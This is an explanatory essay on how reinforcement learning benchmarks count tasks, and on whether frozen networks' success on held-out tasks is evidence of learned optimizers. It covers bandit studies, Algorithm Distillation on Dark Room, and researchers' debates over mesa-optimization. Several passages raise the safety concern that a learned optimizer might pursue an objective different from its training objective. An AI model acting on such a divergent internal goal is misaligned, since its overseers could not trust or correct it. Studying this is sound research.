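# What counts as a distinct task in reinforcement learning benchmarks, and why narrow task distributions make learned-optimizer claims hard to test

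## Learned optimizers, tasks and what success on held-out tasks can show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent is usually a neural network, and a training procedure such as gradient descent sets its numerical weights. Most agents stop improving once training ends and the weights are fixed. Some, however, start badly on a new task and improve with experience, even though their weights no longer change.

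Researchers have offered success on held-out tasks as evidence that training can produce a learning algorithm inside a network. Some have also offered it as evidence for the stronger claim that the network is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches over options for those that score well on some objective. AI safety researchers care about the stronger claim because that objective might differ from the one the network was trained on. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how much the new tasks differ from the training tasks. An agent that learns to reach some squares in a grid and then reaches a new one has done much less than an agent that picks up an unfamiliar game, but papers can report both as success on unseen tasks.

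### Decision processes with a hidden parameter

The standard model of an agent's problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, the probability of each move from one state to the next given an action, a rule that assigns rewards, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an episode is one run from a starting state to the end. In an MDP the agent sees the whole state, so a policy without memory can be optimal.

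Often the agent sees only part of the state, as a card player sees only their own hand. The problem is then a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Memory becomes useful, and in general a policy maps the whole history of observations to an action.

One special kind of partial observability matters for everything that follows. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, had in mind a website and its visitors. A visitor's age, location and device affect what the visitor does next. The site may not know them, and they stay the same throughout the visit. Hallak and colleagues called such a fixed variable the context. In the version that Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the full state is a pair (s, c). The environment draws the context c from a distribution p(c) at the start of an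 episode, draws a starting state that may depend on c, and then holds c constant:

P(s′, c′ | s, c, a) = 0 whenever c′ ≠ c.

The context c can determine the rewards, the dynamics, the starting states and what the agent observes. It might be a physical quantity, an ID number, or the random seed a program uses to generate a game level. When c is held at one value, the problem is an ordinary decision process.

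*Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a small example in which action and context are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. An agent that cannot see the context has no reason to prefer either action, and its average reward is one half. If it has a memory and gets several tries under the same context, it can infer the context from the first try and average a reward of 1 after that. For instance, if action 0 gives no reward, the context is 0, so action 1 will be rewarded on every later try.

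Each value of c is a task instance. A task family is a set of instances that share rules but differ in parameters. The task distribution is p(c), and its support is the set of tasks with non-zero probability. A held-out task is one that the designers kept out of training and used for testing. Meta-reinforcement learning means training an agent on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to further ones. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that must walk to an unknown goal on a circle around its starting point. The goal stays the same for several episodes, which together make up one trial, and then changes. Beck and colleagues also note that training fits the learning procedure to the training tasks, which may make it worse on others.

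### Three claims about an agent that adapts

The weakest claim is that the agent adapts while its weights are frozen. When it adapts by trial and error, using its input history or memory to improve, this is usually called in-context reinforcement learning. A plot of reward against experience is enough to establish that the agent adapts this way. Such a network is a learned learning algorithm in the modest sense that its behaviour improves with experience, even if it can adapt only to different goal positions on a circle.

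A stronger claim is that the network runs a learning algorithm that works beyond the family of tasks it trained on. The reward plot alone cannot establish this. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) write only that researchers have "hypothesized" that the network can handle new tasks because it carries out some reinforcement learning algorithm each time it computes an action.

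The third claim concerns what happens inside the trained network. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of outputs, policies, plans or the like for elements that score high on an objective function, and represents that objective explicitly. The training procedure is the base optimizer. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, that network is a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer. Under their definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer because it does no searching itself, although its designer did.

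Either of these claims can be true without the other. A program that plans chess moves by tree search is an optimizer by this definition even if it never learns from a game. An agent can also adapt to feedback without searching through plans, for example by tallying which of two slot machines has paid more often and playing that one. Bandit experiments have prolonged the dispute over whether to call this learning.

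There is nonetheless an argument linking varied tasks to internal search. Suppose an environment has N instances, each needing a completely distinct policy. The base optimizer has P bits of optimization power to spend, where a bit is one halving of the set of candidate policies. It can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of searching for itself in every instance, and spread the rest over the N instances as ready-made tuning. Hubinger and colleagues take the best x to be the one that maximises

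(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Differentiating shows that one more bit of search by the network is worth having as long as f′(x) < N, which means the base optimizer uses fewer than N bits to produce it, where N is the number of instances. The limit is two bits with two instances and 81 bits with 81, so more diversity gives more reason to expect search.

Much therefore depends on N, which Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote is "somewhat vague", because an environment can be divided into instances at several levels. They suggest holding every level but one constant and varying diversity there. That is reasonable for a toy model, but less help in judging whether a benchmark with 81 tasks is diverse.

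### Eighty-one tasks or one

An agent starts in the middle of a 9 by 9 grid, sees its own position, and receives a reward only on a goal square that it cannot see. Experiments on the Dark Room grid count this as 81 tasks, one for each goal. The same environment and agent can also be described as a single task whose state is the pair (position, goal), with the goal unobserved. Beck and colleagues show that any distribution of MDPs can be rewritten as one POMDP in this way, by putting the identity of the MDP into the hidden state and treating the whole trial as one long episode.

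The best policy for that single problem depends on history, as policies for partially observable problems generally do. Since every square is equally likely to hold the goal, the agent should walk outwards in a spiral, which tests a new square at every step, as fast as any route can. If episodes are long enough to finish the sweep, the spiral reaches the goal after 40 steps on average. In every later episode of the trial, the agent can walk straight to the goal, which takes about 4.4 steps on average. A plot of steps against episodes shows a steep learning curve, even though the weights are frozen throughout and the agent only follows a fixed route and remembers one square.

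A single task can also be split into many. Kirk and colleagues note that one could treat any MDP with random transitions as a collection of deterministic MDPs, with the random seed as the context. One noisy task would then count as as many tasks as there are seeds. They decline to count this way because nobody controls the seed in the real world, which is sensible but still a choice. Hallak and colleagues' reason for keeping contexts separate is also a matter of convenience. Folding a constant context into the state produces one large model with several disconnected chains of states, and separate models would be more compact.

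Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, go further and argue that even a fully observed MDP becomes partially observed once an agent has trained on only some of the conditions it will meet, because the agent cannot tell from limited training which conditions now hold. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, took 21 environments from work on six earlier specialised methods, several of them built for meta-reinforcement learning or for generalisation, and treated them all as partially observed MDPs (POMDPs). An ordinary reinforcement learner with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, did better than the specialised methods on 18 of the 21 without any special machinery for handling many tasks.

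Readers can learn little from the count of 81 tasks, even if it is correct, without knowing how the tasks differ, and in particular whether one short rule covers them all.

### Recognising a task and learning to solve one

The spiral walker never works out how to solve anything. Training has already settled how to reach a goal once its location is known. What remains is to find out which of 81 known situations this is. That is task inference, and Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, give it a precise form. Write w for the task. After a history τ of states x, actions a and rewards r, the probability of each task is

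p(w | τ) ∝ p(w) p(x₀ | w) ∏ₜ P(rₜ, xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ, w).

The probability of each task is proportional to how common the task is, multiplied by how well it predicts each thing that has happened. Humplik and colleagues show that when each task is an MDP, the best agent needs only its current state and this list of probabilities, not the rest of its history. In the grid, the list is easy to keep because every square visited without reward gets zero and the others get equal shares. Hallak and colleagues had earlier written such an agent by hand. It clusters past trajectories into a known number of models, explores briefly, classifies the current trajectory as one of those models, and applies the matching policy.

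In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued on theoretical grounds that training across a task distribution rewards an agent for behaving as if it held a probabilistic model of that distribution. The agent's memory should come to store sufficient statistics, meaning a summary of the past that loses nothing relevant to the decision. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on ten prediction tasks and four tasks with two slot machines, all simple enough to compute the ideal Bayesian solution exactly. The trained networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the ideal. Mikulik and colleagues also fitted maps between the networks' memory states and the ideal agent's statistics, and found that each could approximately simulate the other. The evidence about behaviour is stronger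 than the evidence about memory, because untrained networks often did about as well as trained ones on their measure of how closely the memory states matched. They suspect this is an artefact of the method.

So a frozen network can improve with experience, even optimally, just by inferring which task it faces within a family it learned in training. Moeini and colleagues report a cruder version of this as one hypothesis about early systems, which adapted well only to tasks resembling their training tasks. The hypothesis is that the network identifies similar training tasks and acts as if it faced one of them. Moeini and colleagues add that newer systems generalise further, and that the reason is an open problem.

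A decent reply to all this is that inference over a large enough family of tasks is learning. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) mentions networks trained to predict the outputs of short programs for a simple universal computer. Identifying the right program in a family like that comes close to discovering a pattern from scratch. The reply seems right, but it makes the answer depend on which tasks are in the family. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) describes a family of racetracks that differ only in how slippery they are. The agent must know how to drive, and it must find out how slippery the current track is. If training supplied all of the driving skill, the agent has only one number left to infer at test time, and calling the result a general learning algorithm is an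 overstatement.

### The inference as a ratio of likelihoods

Two explanations compete when an agent succeeds on held-out tasks. Either the network contains a general algorithm, or it contains a narrow rule, a simple strategy that succeeds across one task family and is useless outside it. Bayes' theorem says how far a success should move someone between them:

odds after = odds before × P(success | general algorithm) / P(success | narrow rule).

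Suppose the held-out task is a new goal square in the familiar grid. A general algorithm should succeed with probability 0.95, say, and the spiral with probability 0.90, allowing for the chance that training left the rule imperfect. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so a reader who gave the general algorithm a 20 per cent chance beforehand should now give it about 21 per cent.

Now suppose the held-out task has unfamiliar rules. A general algorithm might well fail, so put its chance of success at 0.6. The narrow rule could succeed only by luck, at 0.02. The ratio is 30, and the same reader goes from 20 per cent to 88. The second agent may have the much lower score and still be the much better evidence. (All four probabilities are invented for illustration. The arithmetic is the point.)

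Adding more held-out tasks from the same family does little to strengthen a weak test. If each success independently multiplied the odds by 1.06, about 63 of them would match the single success on unfamiliar rules. But the successes are not independent. The uncertainty was about whether the network had learned the spiral properly, and ten successes mostly settle that, so a network that has found ten held-out goals will find the rest. Humplik and colleagues trained on 100 tasks and tested on 1,000 held-out ones. A test set of that size accurately measures average performance on the family, but it adds very little evidence about whether the agent can do anything else.

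A task far from the training tasks can also be a poor test. Kirk and colleagues observe that it is easy to construct contextual decision processes in which generalising to new contexts is impossible without strong prior knowledge of them. On such a task both explanations predict failure, so the ratio returns to about 1. A test is informative if a general learner could pass it with the available experience but a narrow rule could not.

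The lower of the two probabilities is easier to estimate, because researchers can write the narrow rule and measure its score on the held-out tasks. The higher one can't be measured as directly because "a general algorithm" is not a specific program, but a standard reinforcement learning algorithm given the same amount of experience provides at least a rough reference.

The claim about optimizers requires a different comparison, between a network that searches internally and one that learns just as well without searching. If the two behave identically, every behavioural test has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, whatever the task. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training on very varied tasks is more likely to produce search, which gives success on such tasks some indirect weight. Further evidence has to come from inside the network. They warn that this would be hard to get too, because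 people can understand so little of a network's workings and "optimizer" has no precise general definition.

### What a test set leaves out

Designers can hold out an instance, a family or a whole domain. In the racetrack example, a held-out instance is a degree of slipperiness not seen in training. A held-out family would be a new kind of job for the same car, such as parking in a marked bay, with the same controls but a different goal. A held-out domain could be a card game, which shares no states or actions with driving. A narrow rule usually scores worse at each broader level, so success there is usually stronger evidence that a rule generalizes.

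Test instances can also differ in how far they are from the training instances. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates interpolation, where test contexts fall within the limits of the training contexts, from extrapolation, where they fall outside. When several parameters vary, a test can involve both, such as slipperiness within the training range and a car heavier than any in training. It also matters which parameter changes. In Kirk and colleagues' example, an agent that stacks blocks might be given blocks of a new colour, which doesn't change the physics, or have to stack more blocks than it ever has before.

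A separate question is how the test distribution relates to the training distribution, which coin flips illustrate more clearly than grids. Genewein and colleagues train networks to predict flips of a coin whose bias varies from trial to trial, with every bias equally likely. The ideal predictor is Laplace's formula, which gives the next flip a probability of (h + 1) / (n + 2) of landing heads after h heads in n flips.

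When biases come from a continuous range, practically every new coin used to test this predictor has a bias that never came up in training, and the formula handles all of them. Such a held-out task is unseen but entirely ordinary, and Genewein and colleagues do not count it as "substantially" novel. They reserve that word for tasks that need behaviour different from that of any predictor in the training mixture.

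The next test uses a mixture in which every coin has a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8. These tasks are out of distribution because the frequencies have changed, but both biases lie within the training support, so the formula still works tolerably. It does lose some accuracy. After seven heads in ten flips, it gives the next head a probability of 0.67, while a predictor designed for this mixture would give 0.80.

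The final test source strictly alternates heads and tails and lies outside the support. After any even number of flips, the formula gives the next head a probability of one half. Hoppmann and Scholz define out-of-distribution tasks as those not drawn from the training distribution, which covers both the two-coin mixture and the alternating source. The formula fails only on the alternating source, so papers that use the label also need to state whether the test tasks lie outside the support.

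Even "outside the support" can mislead when the designers removed the test tasks by hand. Suppose they train on 60 of the 81 goal squares and test on the other 21. Those 21 squares had zero probability under the training distribution, so they lie outside its support. An agent that had memorised the 60 training goals and considered no others would fail on them. Success therefore rules out a memorised list, but not the spiral, which covers the whole grid whichever squares the designers left out.

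In all these cases, someone knows the training distribution and can check it. Nobody can write down the distribution for the largest models, which are trained on enormous collections of text and other data, and Genewein and colleagues accept that it may be hard to say what counts as substantially novel at this scale. A tester who doesn't know what the training covered has no good way to estimate how well a narrow rule would have done.

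## Bandits: when adapting to feedback is called a learning algorithm

A multi-armed bandit is a slot machine with several arms, each of which pays out with its own fixed probability. The player does not know the probabilities and has a limited number of pulls. Pulling the arm that has paid best so far earns money now, but trying a less-used arm might reveal a better one. The bandit is a decision process with only one state, and the payout probabilities are its hidden context. Each set of probabilities is a task instance, and the training distribution over these instances can be written in one line, unlike that of a large language model.

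Statisticians and computer scientists have long written rules for playing bandits and called those rules learning algorithms. So when a network with frozen weights plays bandits well, it is natural to say it contains a learning algorithm too. In 2020, AI safety researchers argued about how informative this is.

### Training a network on a stream of bandits

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, gave a small recurrent network a new two-armed bandit every 100 pulls and reset its memory each time. They drew each arm's payout probability independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Before each pull, the network received its last action, the resulting reward and the pull number. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the network's weights over 20,000 bandits to increase the total reward.

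For the test, they set the learning rate to zero and ran 300 new bandits. The weights could no longer change, but the activity in the network's memory still could. They measured regret, the expected reward lost by pulling the worse arm:

R_T = Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ)), summed over pulls t = 1 to T,

where μ* is the payout probability of the better arm and μ(aₜ) that of the arm pulled at time t.

The network had less regret than two well-known bandit algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average reward that is larger for arms it has tried less. Thompson sampling draws a random estimate of each arm's payoff from its current probability distribution and plays the arm with the highest estimate. The network did worse than the Gittins index, whose score for each arm includes the value of learning more about it. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training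 configurations. Wang and colleagues chose the five using half the test bandits and scored them on the other half. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, it played at chance level, as any strategy would without information about rewards.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, used nearly the same design for bandits and larger decision processes. At each step, their network received the current state, its last action, the reward and a flag that marked the end of an episode. It kept its memory across episodes of the same task and lost it when the task changed. They tested it on 1,000 bandits in each of nine settings, four of which appear below with the average total reward.

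| Setting | Random | ε-greedy | UCB | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 5 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 75.4 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 5 arms, 500 pulls | 249.8 | 388.2 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 413.6 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The ε-greedy rule picks a random arm with a small probability ε and otherwise plays the arm with the best average reward so far. For comparison, a player who knew from the start which of five arms was best would earn an average total reward of about 83 over 100 pulls.

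The network's slight lead over the Gittins index at 100 pulls does not mean that it beat a perfect player, because the index is optimal for endless games in which later rewards count for less. Duan and colleagues state this condition correctly, and they also had to approximate the index. Wang and colleagues mistakenly describe it as optimal for games of fixed length.

With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network scored well below the Gittins player. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins player's choices, and it matched the Gittins score. The network could therefore represent a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found.

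The pattern was similar on random decision processes with ten states and five actions. Over 10 episodes the network earned 156.2, against 150.2 for the best hand-designed method. Over 100 episodes it earned 1,913.7, against 1,973.9 for the best hand-designed method. Duan and colleagues attribute the network's lead over 10 episodes to a learned tendency to stop exploring sooner when there is too little time to learn the whole process.

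The win over UCB by Wang and colleagues' network is partly a sign of specialisation. UCB has a guarantee that holds for any set of payout probabilities, and its designers had very long games in mind. The network had trained on two-armed games of exactly 100 pulls, with payout probabilities drawn from the same distribution as in the test.

### The argument over Botvinick's account

The dispute began when Adam Scholl wrote up an interview with Matt Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research and a co-author of the 2016 bandit paper. Botvinick said his group had started with one learning algorithm and seen another emerge "out of thin air". He thought this would happen whenever a system had a memory, reinforcement learning trained its weights, and the training was a series of related tasks.

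Scholl considered this a fairly clear example of a learned optimizer and tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce them. Daniel Kokotajlo at first agreed it was evidence that learned optimizers were "likely and hard to avoid", but became less sure after reading the objections.

The main objection came from Rohin Shah, who called the result "extremely basic RL theory". The player cannot see which arm is best, so the best policy must depend on past rewards. Reinforcement learning tends to find good policies for easy problems with plenty of data, so a network trained on bandits should learn to try the arms and then favour the better one. Anyone who knew this had no reason to change their mind when a network did so. Shah compared this behaviour to that of a network that plays the video game Pong and moves the paddle according to where the ball is.

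Shah thought it reasonable to describe the network both as responding to its observations and as having given rise to a separate learning algorithm. But he objected to treating the result as evidence about whether networks search internally. A network that has trained successfully on bandits will almost certainly adapt to a new one, whether it searches or not, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

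Two replies to Shah had some merit. Scholl pointed out that the DeepMind researchers, who had published on machine learning before, seemed surprised by their own result. Shah admitted that he could not explain this and that it counted against his claim that any reinforcement learning researcher would have predicted the result. Another participant asked why anyone should expect training to find the optimal policy. Shah agreed that training often fails without heavy tuning, but thought bandits were too easy for this to matter much. The table's results are consistent with his view for small bandits, but with 50 arms the prediction that training finds the optimum was noticeably off.

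Evan Hubinger agreed with Shah that the result was not new and gave no information about the network's internal structure. Scholl found this puzzling, because in 2019 Hubinger and his co-authors had named these two lines of work as the closest existing research had come to producing learned optimizers. The two positions are compatible, since one can think a system resembles an optimizer more than others do and still lack evidence that it is one.

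Hubinger also explained why the adaptation has to happen inside the network. The base optimizer can use a reward only after the network has acted and received it. If acting well requires working something out beforehand, the network has to work it out. This argument applies equally whether the network searches or follows a fixed rule.

Scholl also made an argument based on the brain. In a 2018 neuroscience paper, Botvinick, Wang and others proposed that the dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex much as their training algorithm had trained the network. If so, and if the prefrontal cortex searches through options, then at least one general learner contains a learned optimizer. Part of the support for this proposal came from networks that reproduced the behaviour of monkeys and people on bandit-like tasks. But anything that plays such tasks well will behave similarly, whatever goes on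 inside it, so Shah's objection applies to that evidence too.

### Repeating the winner or counting wins

Nevan Wichers made the objection concrete by proposing a rule that could explain such results without any internal search, meaning the policy would not have to consider and evaluate its possible actions. Nine times out of ten, the policy would choose the option that brought the highest reward over the last ten steps, and otherwise it would choose at random.

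Another participant replied that researchers in the field had in mind something better than a play-the-winner rule. That rule is suboptimal, and a single unit in the network could carry it out. The networks instead approximate Bayesian inference, and their memory states come to hold the sufficient statistics of the optimal solution. Two short games show how the strategies differ.

Suppose that the payout probabilities of arms A and B are independent and that every value is equally likely. Laplace's formula for coin flips then applies to each arm, so after w wins and l losses the next pull has an expected payout of

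(w + 1) / (w + l + 2).

The simplest repeat-the-winner rule is to stay with an arm that has just paid and leave one that has not. Suppose that in a seven-pull game, B loses on the first pull, then A wins four times and loses once. Both this rule and a Bayesian player could have produced that sequence, since both would leave B after its loss and stay with A while it paid. On the last pull, the repeat-the-winner rule switches to B because A has just lost. The Bayesian player computes an expected payout of (4 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 0.71 for A and (0 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 0.33 for B, so it stays with A. The last pull gives a clean comparison because no later pull can use what it reveals, so only the expected payout matters.

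Wichers's rule uses a longer history and would usually stay with A here too. A game of 21 pulls can separate it from the Bayesian player. Suppose the first ten pulls all go to A and nine of them win. In the next ten, A wins two of its five pulls and B wins three of its five. B has the better record over those last ten pulls, so Wichers's rule nearly always picks B for the final pull. The Bayesian player uses all 20 results, estimates A's chance of winning at (11 + 1) / (15 + 2) = 0.71 and B's at (3 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 0.57, and picks A.

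Scores can therefore distinguish the two strategies, but only if the game is long enough. Of the strategies Duan and colleagues tested, ε-greedy is the closest to Wichers's rule, though it is somewhat stronger because it never discards old pulls and because they tuned ε for each setting. With five arms, ε-greedy earned 6.6 over 10 pulls and the trained network earned 6.7. Over 500 pulls, the gap widened, with ε-greedy earning 388.2 and the network 401.6. Their version of ε-greedy also starts each arm with one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, so its estimates match those in the formula above, and its weakness must lie in how it explores.

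Wichers was discussing a task with images, based on monkey experiments where the payouts changed from time to time, so forgetting old results is sensible. But a fixed window of ten steps does not fit everything Scholl reported, because the 2018 network adapted faster when payouts were volatile and more slowly when they were stable, as people do.

Mikulik and colleagues found that trained networks closely matched ideal Bayesian players on two-armed bandits, which is more direct evidence than total reward. The reply to Wichers correctly described what these networks do.

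The evidence that the networks do this by keeping the right statistics is weaker. When the arms are independent and each pull either gives a reward or doesn't, the ideal player needs only the wins and losses on each arm and the number of pulls left. A network that merely repeats the winner doesn't need to store those counts, so checking whether a network's memory contains them is a sensible test. But untrained networks often passed it too, so finding the counts in memory doesn't show that a network uses them. Untrained networks probably pass because even a randomly wired recurrent network retains traces of its recent inputs, and a flexible enough map can reconstruct the counts from those traces.

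The reply did not refute Wichers's main point. It described the networks as doing "amortized" inference, meaning that training does the heavy computation in advance and stores the result in the weights. A network like this could keep its counts and look up the next action in something like a table. That strategy is far better than repeating the winner, but it still involves no search.

### Optimal for one prior

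*Meta-learned models of cognition* cites Mikulik, Ortega and their colleagues as showing that meta-learning can construct "Bayes-optimal learning algorithms". A Bayes-optimal algorithm has the best average score only for one prior, meaning one distribution over tasks, so another algorithm may do better on a different distribution.

A player with one pull left has seen four wins and two losses on arm A and one win on arm B. If the arms are independent, the expected payouts are 5/8 ≈ 0.63 for A and 2/3 ≈ 0.67 for B, so B is the better choice.

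Suppose instead that the arms mirror each other, so that B's payout probability is always 1 minus A's. Wang and colleagues also trained networks on bandits like this. The win on B now counts as a loss on A, so the record amounts to four results in favour of A and three against. A's expected payout is 5/9 = 0.56 and B's is 0.44, so the player should choose A. Two Bayes-optimal players can therefore see the same seven pulls and choose different arms, because each choice is optimal only for the distribution of bandits that player trained on.

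If a prior gives a task zero probability, no amount of experience can raise it. Suppose that arm A pays only when the previous pull was of arm B. A player who keeps separate counts for two fixed probabilities can't represent that pattern and will never discover it, though a general algorithm might. Wang and colleagues make this qualification in the body of their paper, where they conclude that the network learns a "prior-dependent bandit algorithm".

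They also tested networks on distributions other than those used in training and report that the learned algorithm generalises to related ones "to a certain extent". The strength of this evidence depends on how the test distribution differs from the training one. In their medium version of the mirrored bandit, one arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. The probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 in the easy version, and 0.6 and 0.4 in the hard one. For a network trained on the medium version, the probabilities in the other two are outside the training support.

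That sounds demanding until one works out the best policy. Let d be the number of results in favour of A minus the number against, counted as above, and let p be the payout probability of the better arm. If either arm is equally likely to be the better one, the odds that it is A are

(p / (1 − p))^d.

With d = 2, the odds that A is the better arm are 81 to 1 in the easy version, 9 to 1 in the medium and 2.25 to 1 in the hard. The player's confidence should vary widely, but in every version the right choice is A if d is positive and B if it is negative. The player also has no reason to explore, because pulling either arm is equally informative. One counter is enough to play all three versions optimally, so success on the easy and hard ones adds almost no evidence beyond success on the medium one. Moving a network from independent arms to mirrored ones is a better test, because the right choices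 change.

### Search, control and finding the right task

Abram Demski responded to Wichers's objection by distinguishing two kinds of optimization. Selection means looking through possibilities and picking one, as a search program does. Control means steering towards a goal from moment to moment without being able to try the alternatives first, as a thermostat or a guided missile does. Wichers's rule is at most a controller. Demski thought a learned reinforcement learning algorithm would still be more worrying than a thermostat, because it could adapt to new situations and behave in unforeseen ways.

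On a two-armed bandit, it is hard even to define the difference between a player that searches and one that only reacts. A player that computes a value for each arm and picks the arm with the larger value has searched a space of two options. Subtracting one value from the other and checking the sign leads to the same choices, but a player that does this has arguably just reacted.

Scholl thought harder tasks gave better evidence. Duan and colleagues had also trained their network to find targets in random mazes, and he could not see how it could do so quickly without something one might reasonably call searching. But an agent that walks down corridors until it sees the target is searching the maze. To be a learned optimizer in Hubinger's sense, it would have to search internally, for example by comparing possible routes before it moves. The spiral walker in the 9 by 9 grid also finds its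 goal quickly, without making any such comparison.

He also cited a test that researchers had designed to detect planning. In the standard version of this two-step task, each first choice usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and the two places give rewards at different rates. If an agent goes left, lands in the place that right usually leads to, and gets a reward, an agent that repeats rewarded choices will go left again. A planner will go right, because right is more likely to lead back to the same place. The researchers took planner-like choices as evidence that the network was planning.

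However, a rule with no lookahead can produce the same pattern. After the usual transition, the rule is to stay if there was a reward and switch if there was not, and after the unusual transition it is the opposite. This rule suits every round of the task, and a network trained on many rounds has ample opportunity to learn it.

Demski conceded to Shah that the bandit results were only a small amount of evidence, and said he had no idea whether they showed a true learning algorithm or just a good model of the training tasks. He saw a fuzzy spectrum between the two and thought a network's place on it mattered for safety. Training tightly constrains what a network will do if it only works out which known task it faces, but a network that can pick up new abilities as it goes might become good at things its designers never tested. A participant writing as Vaniver made the same distinction between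 locating a task and learning one, and said the multi-armed bandit was "definitely" a case of locating.

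## Dark Room: every goal location counted as a task

In a bandit, an agent only has to pull arms to find which one gives the most reward. In Dark Room, a 9 by 9 grid with a hidden goal, it also has to move around, explore and find its way back. The grid became a standard test after Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* that a network with frozen weights could learn there by trial and error. They claimed that training the network on records of other agents learning had copied a reinforcement learning algorithm into it. Some people interested in AI safety took this as strong evidence of a learned optimizer.

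### From learning histories to a frozen network

For Algorithm Distillation, Laskin and colleagues first trained many separate agents, each on a single task, with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. They saved each agent's observations, actions and rewards throughout training, as it improved, and call this record a learning history.

They then trained a transformer on these histories. A transformer is the kind of network behind most large language models. It predicts the next item in a sequence from the earlier items it can see at once, which make up its context window. Here the sequence consisted of observations, actions and rewards, and the network had to predict which action the learning agent took next. Its weights θ were adjusted to reduce the loss

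L(θ) = − Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾, oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾),

where n numbers the histories, oₜ is the observation at step t, hₜ₋₁ is everything that happened before it, and aₜ is the action the agent actually took. The loss is low when the network gives those actions a high probability. Rewards appear only among the inputs, so the training never pays the network for earning any. In this respect it differs from RL² and the other bandit work, where reward drove the training.

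The window has to cover several episodes because, within one episode, a learning agent behaves much like an agent with a fixed policy. Over several episodes the learning agent improves, so an accurate prediction of its next action is often a slightly better action than the ones in the window. Laskin and colleagues therefore say that the network learns a "policy improvement operator".

They froze the weights, emptied the window and let the network's own predictions control an agent on a test task. The resulting steps filled the window, and once it was full, the oldest dropped out. They gave the network no demonstrations and didn't tell it where the goal was. If its reward rises from one episode to the next, the improvement can only come from what is in the window.

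### The dark rooms and the water maze

In the standard Dark Room, the agent starts each 20-step episode at the centre. At each step it can move one square in any of four directions or stay still. Every step on the goal square gives a reward of 1. The harder version uses a 17 by 17 room and gives a reward of 1 only once per episode, so early on the agent mostly receives zero reward.

Watermaze is a three-dimensional environment based on an experiment on spatial memory. The agent looks for a hidden platform in a pool and sees only a small colour image from where it stands. It chooses from eight actions at each step, and an episode lasts 50 steps. Coloured patterns on the walls help it remember places. The platform can be anywhere in a continuous space, so Laskin and colleagues describe the number of goals as infinite.

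They collected 2,000 learning histories for the dark rooms with the A3C algorithm, running 100 copies of the agent in parallel, and 4,000 for Watermaze with the DQN algorithm, running 16 copies. The frozen network then improved from episode to episode in every environment. In the dark rooms it eventually did as well as an RL² agent trained for a billion steps, and in Watermaze it came within 13 per cent of such an agent's performance. It needed much less experience to improve than A3C or DQN did, although those algorithms ended up with slightly higher scores.

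Laskin and colleagues chose environments that an agent could solve only by trial and error. Each environment had many tasks, the agent could not tell from its observations which task it faced, and the episodes were short enough for several to fit in the context window. The rising scores are therefore good evidence for the weakest of the three claims, that the agent adapts while its weights are frozen.

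### Marks's objection

The Dark Room tasks differed only in which square was the goal. The AI safety researcher Sam Marks thought they counted as different only under a "pathologically narrow notion" of a task. In November 2022, he wrote that many people he knew had misunderstood the experiment. They thought the network had trained on very different tasks, such as a range of Atari games, and had then learned an unfamiliar one.

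He suggested a rule that would be enough to do well. If the window contains an episode that ended with a reward, the agent goes to where it was at the end of that episode. Otherwise, it moves more or less at random. As worded, the rule doesn't cover episodes in which a wandering agent crosses the goal but ends somewhere else. Returning to wherever it last found reward covers those too.

Once the agent has found the goal, this rule collects an average reward of about 16.5 out of a possible 20 across all 81 goal squares. If the rows and columns are numbered from −4 to 4, with the start at (0, 0), the average distance from the centre along one axis is 2 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 9 = 20/9, so the average walk to the goal takes 40/9 steps, or about 4.4. An agent whose goal is d steps away collects its first reward on step d and another on every step after that, for a total of 21 − d, or 20 if the goal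 is at the centre.

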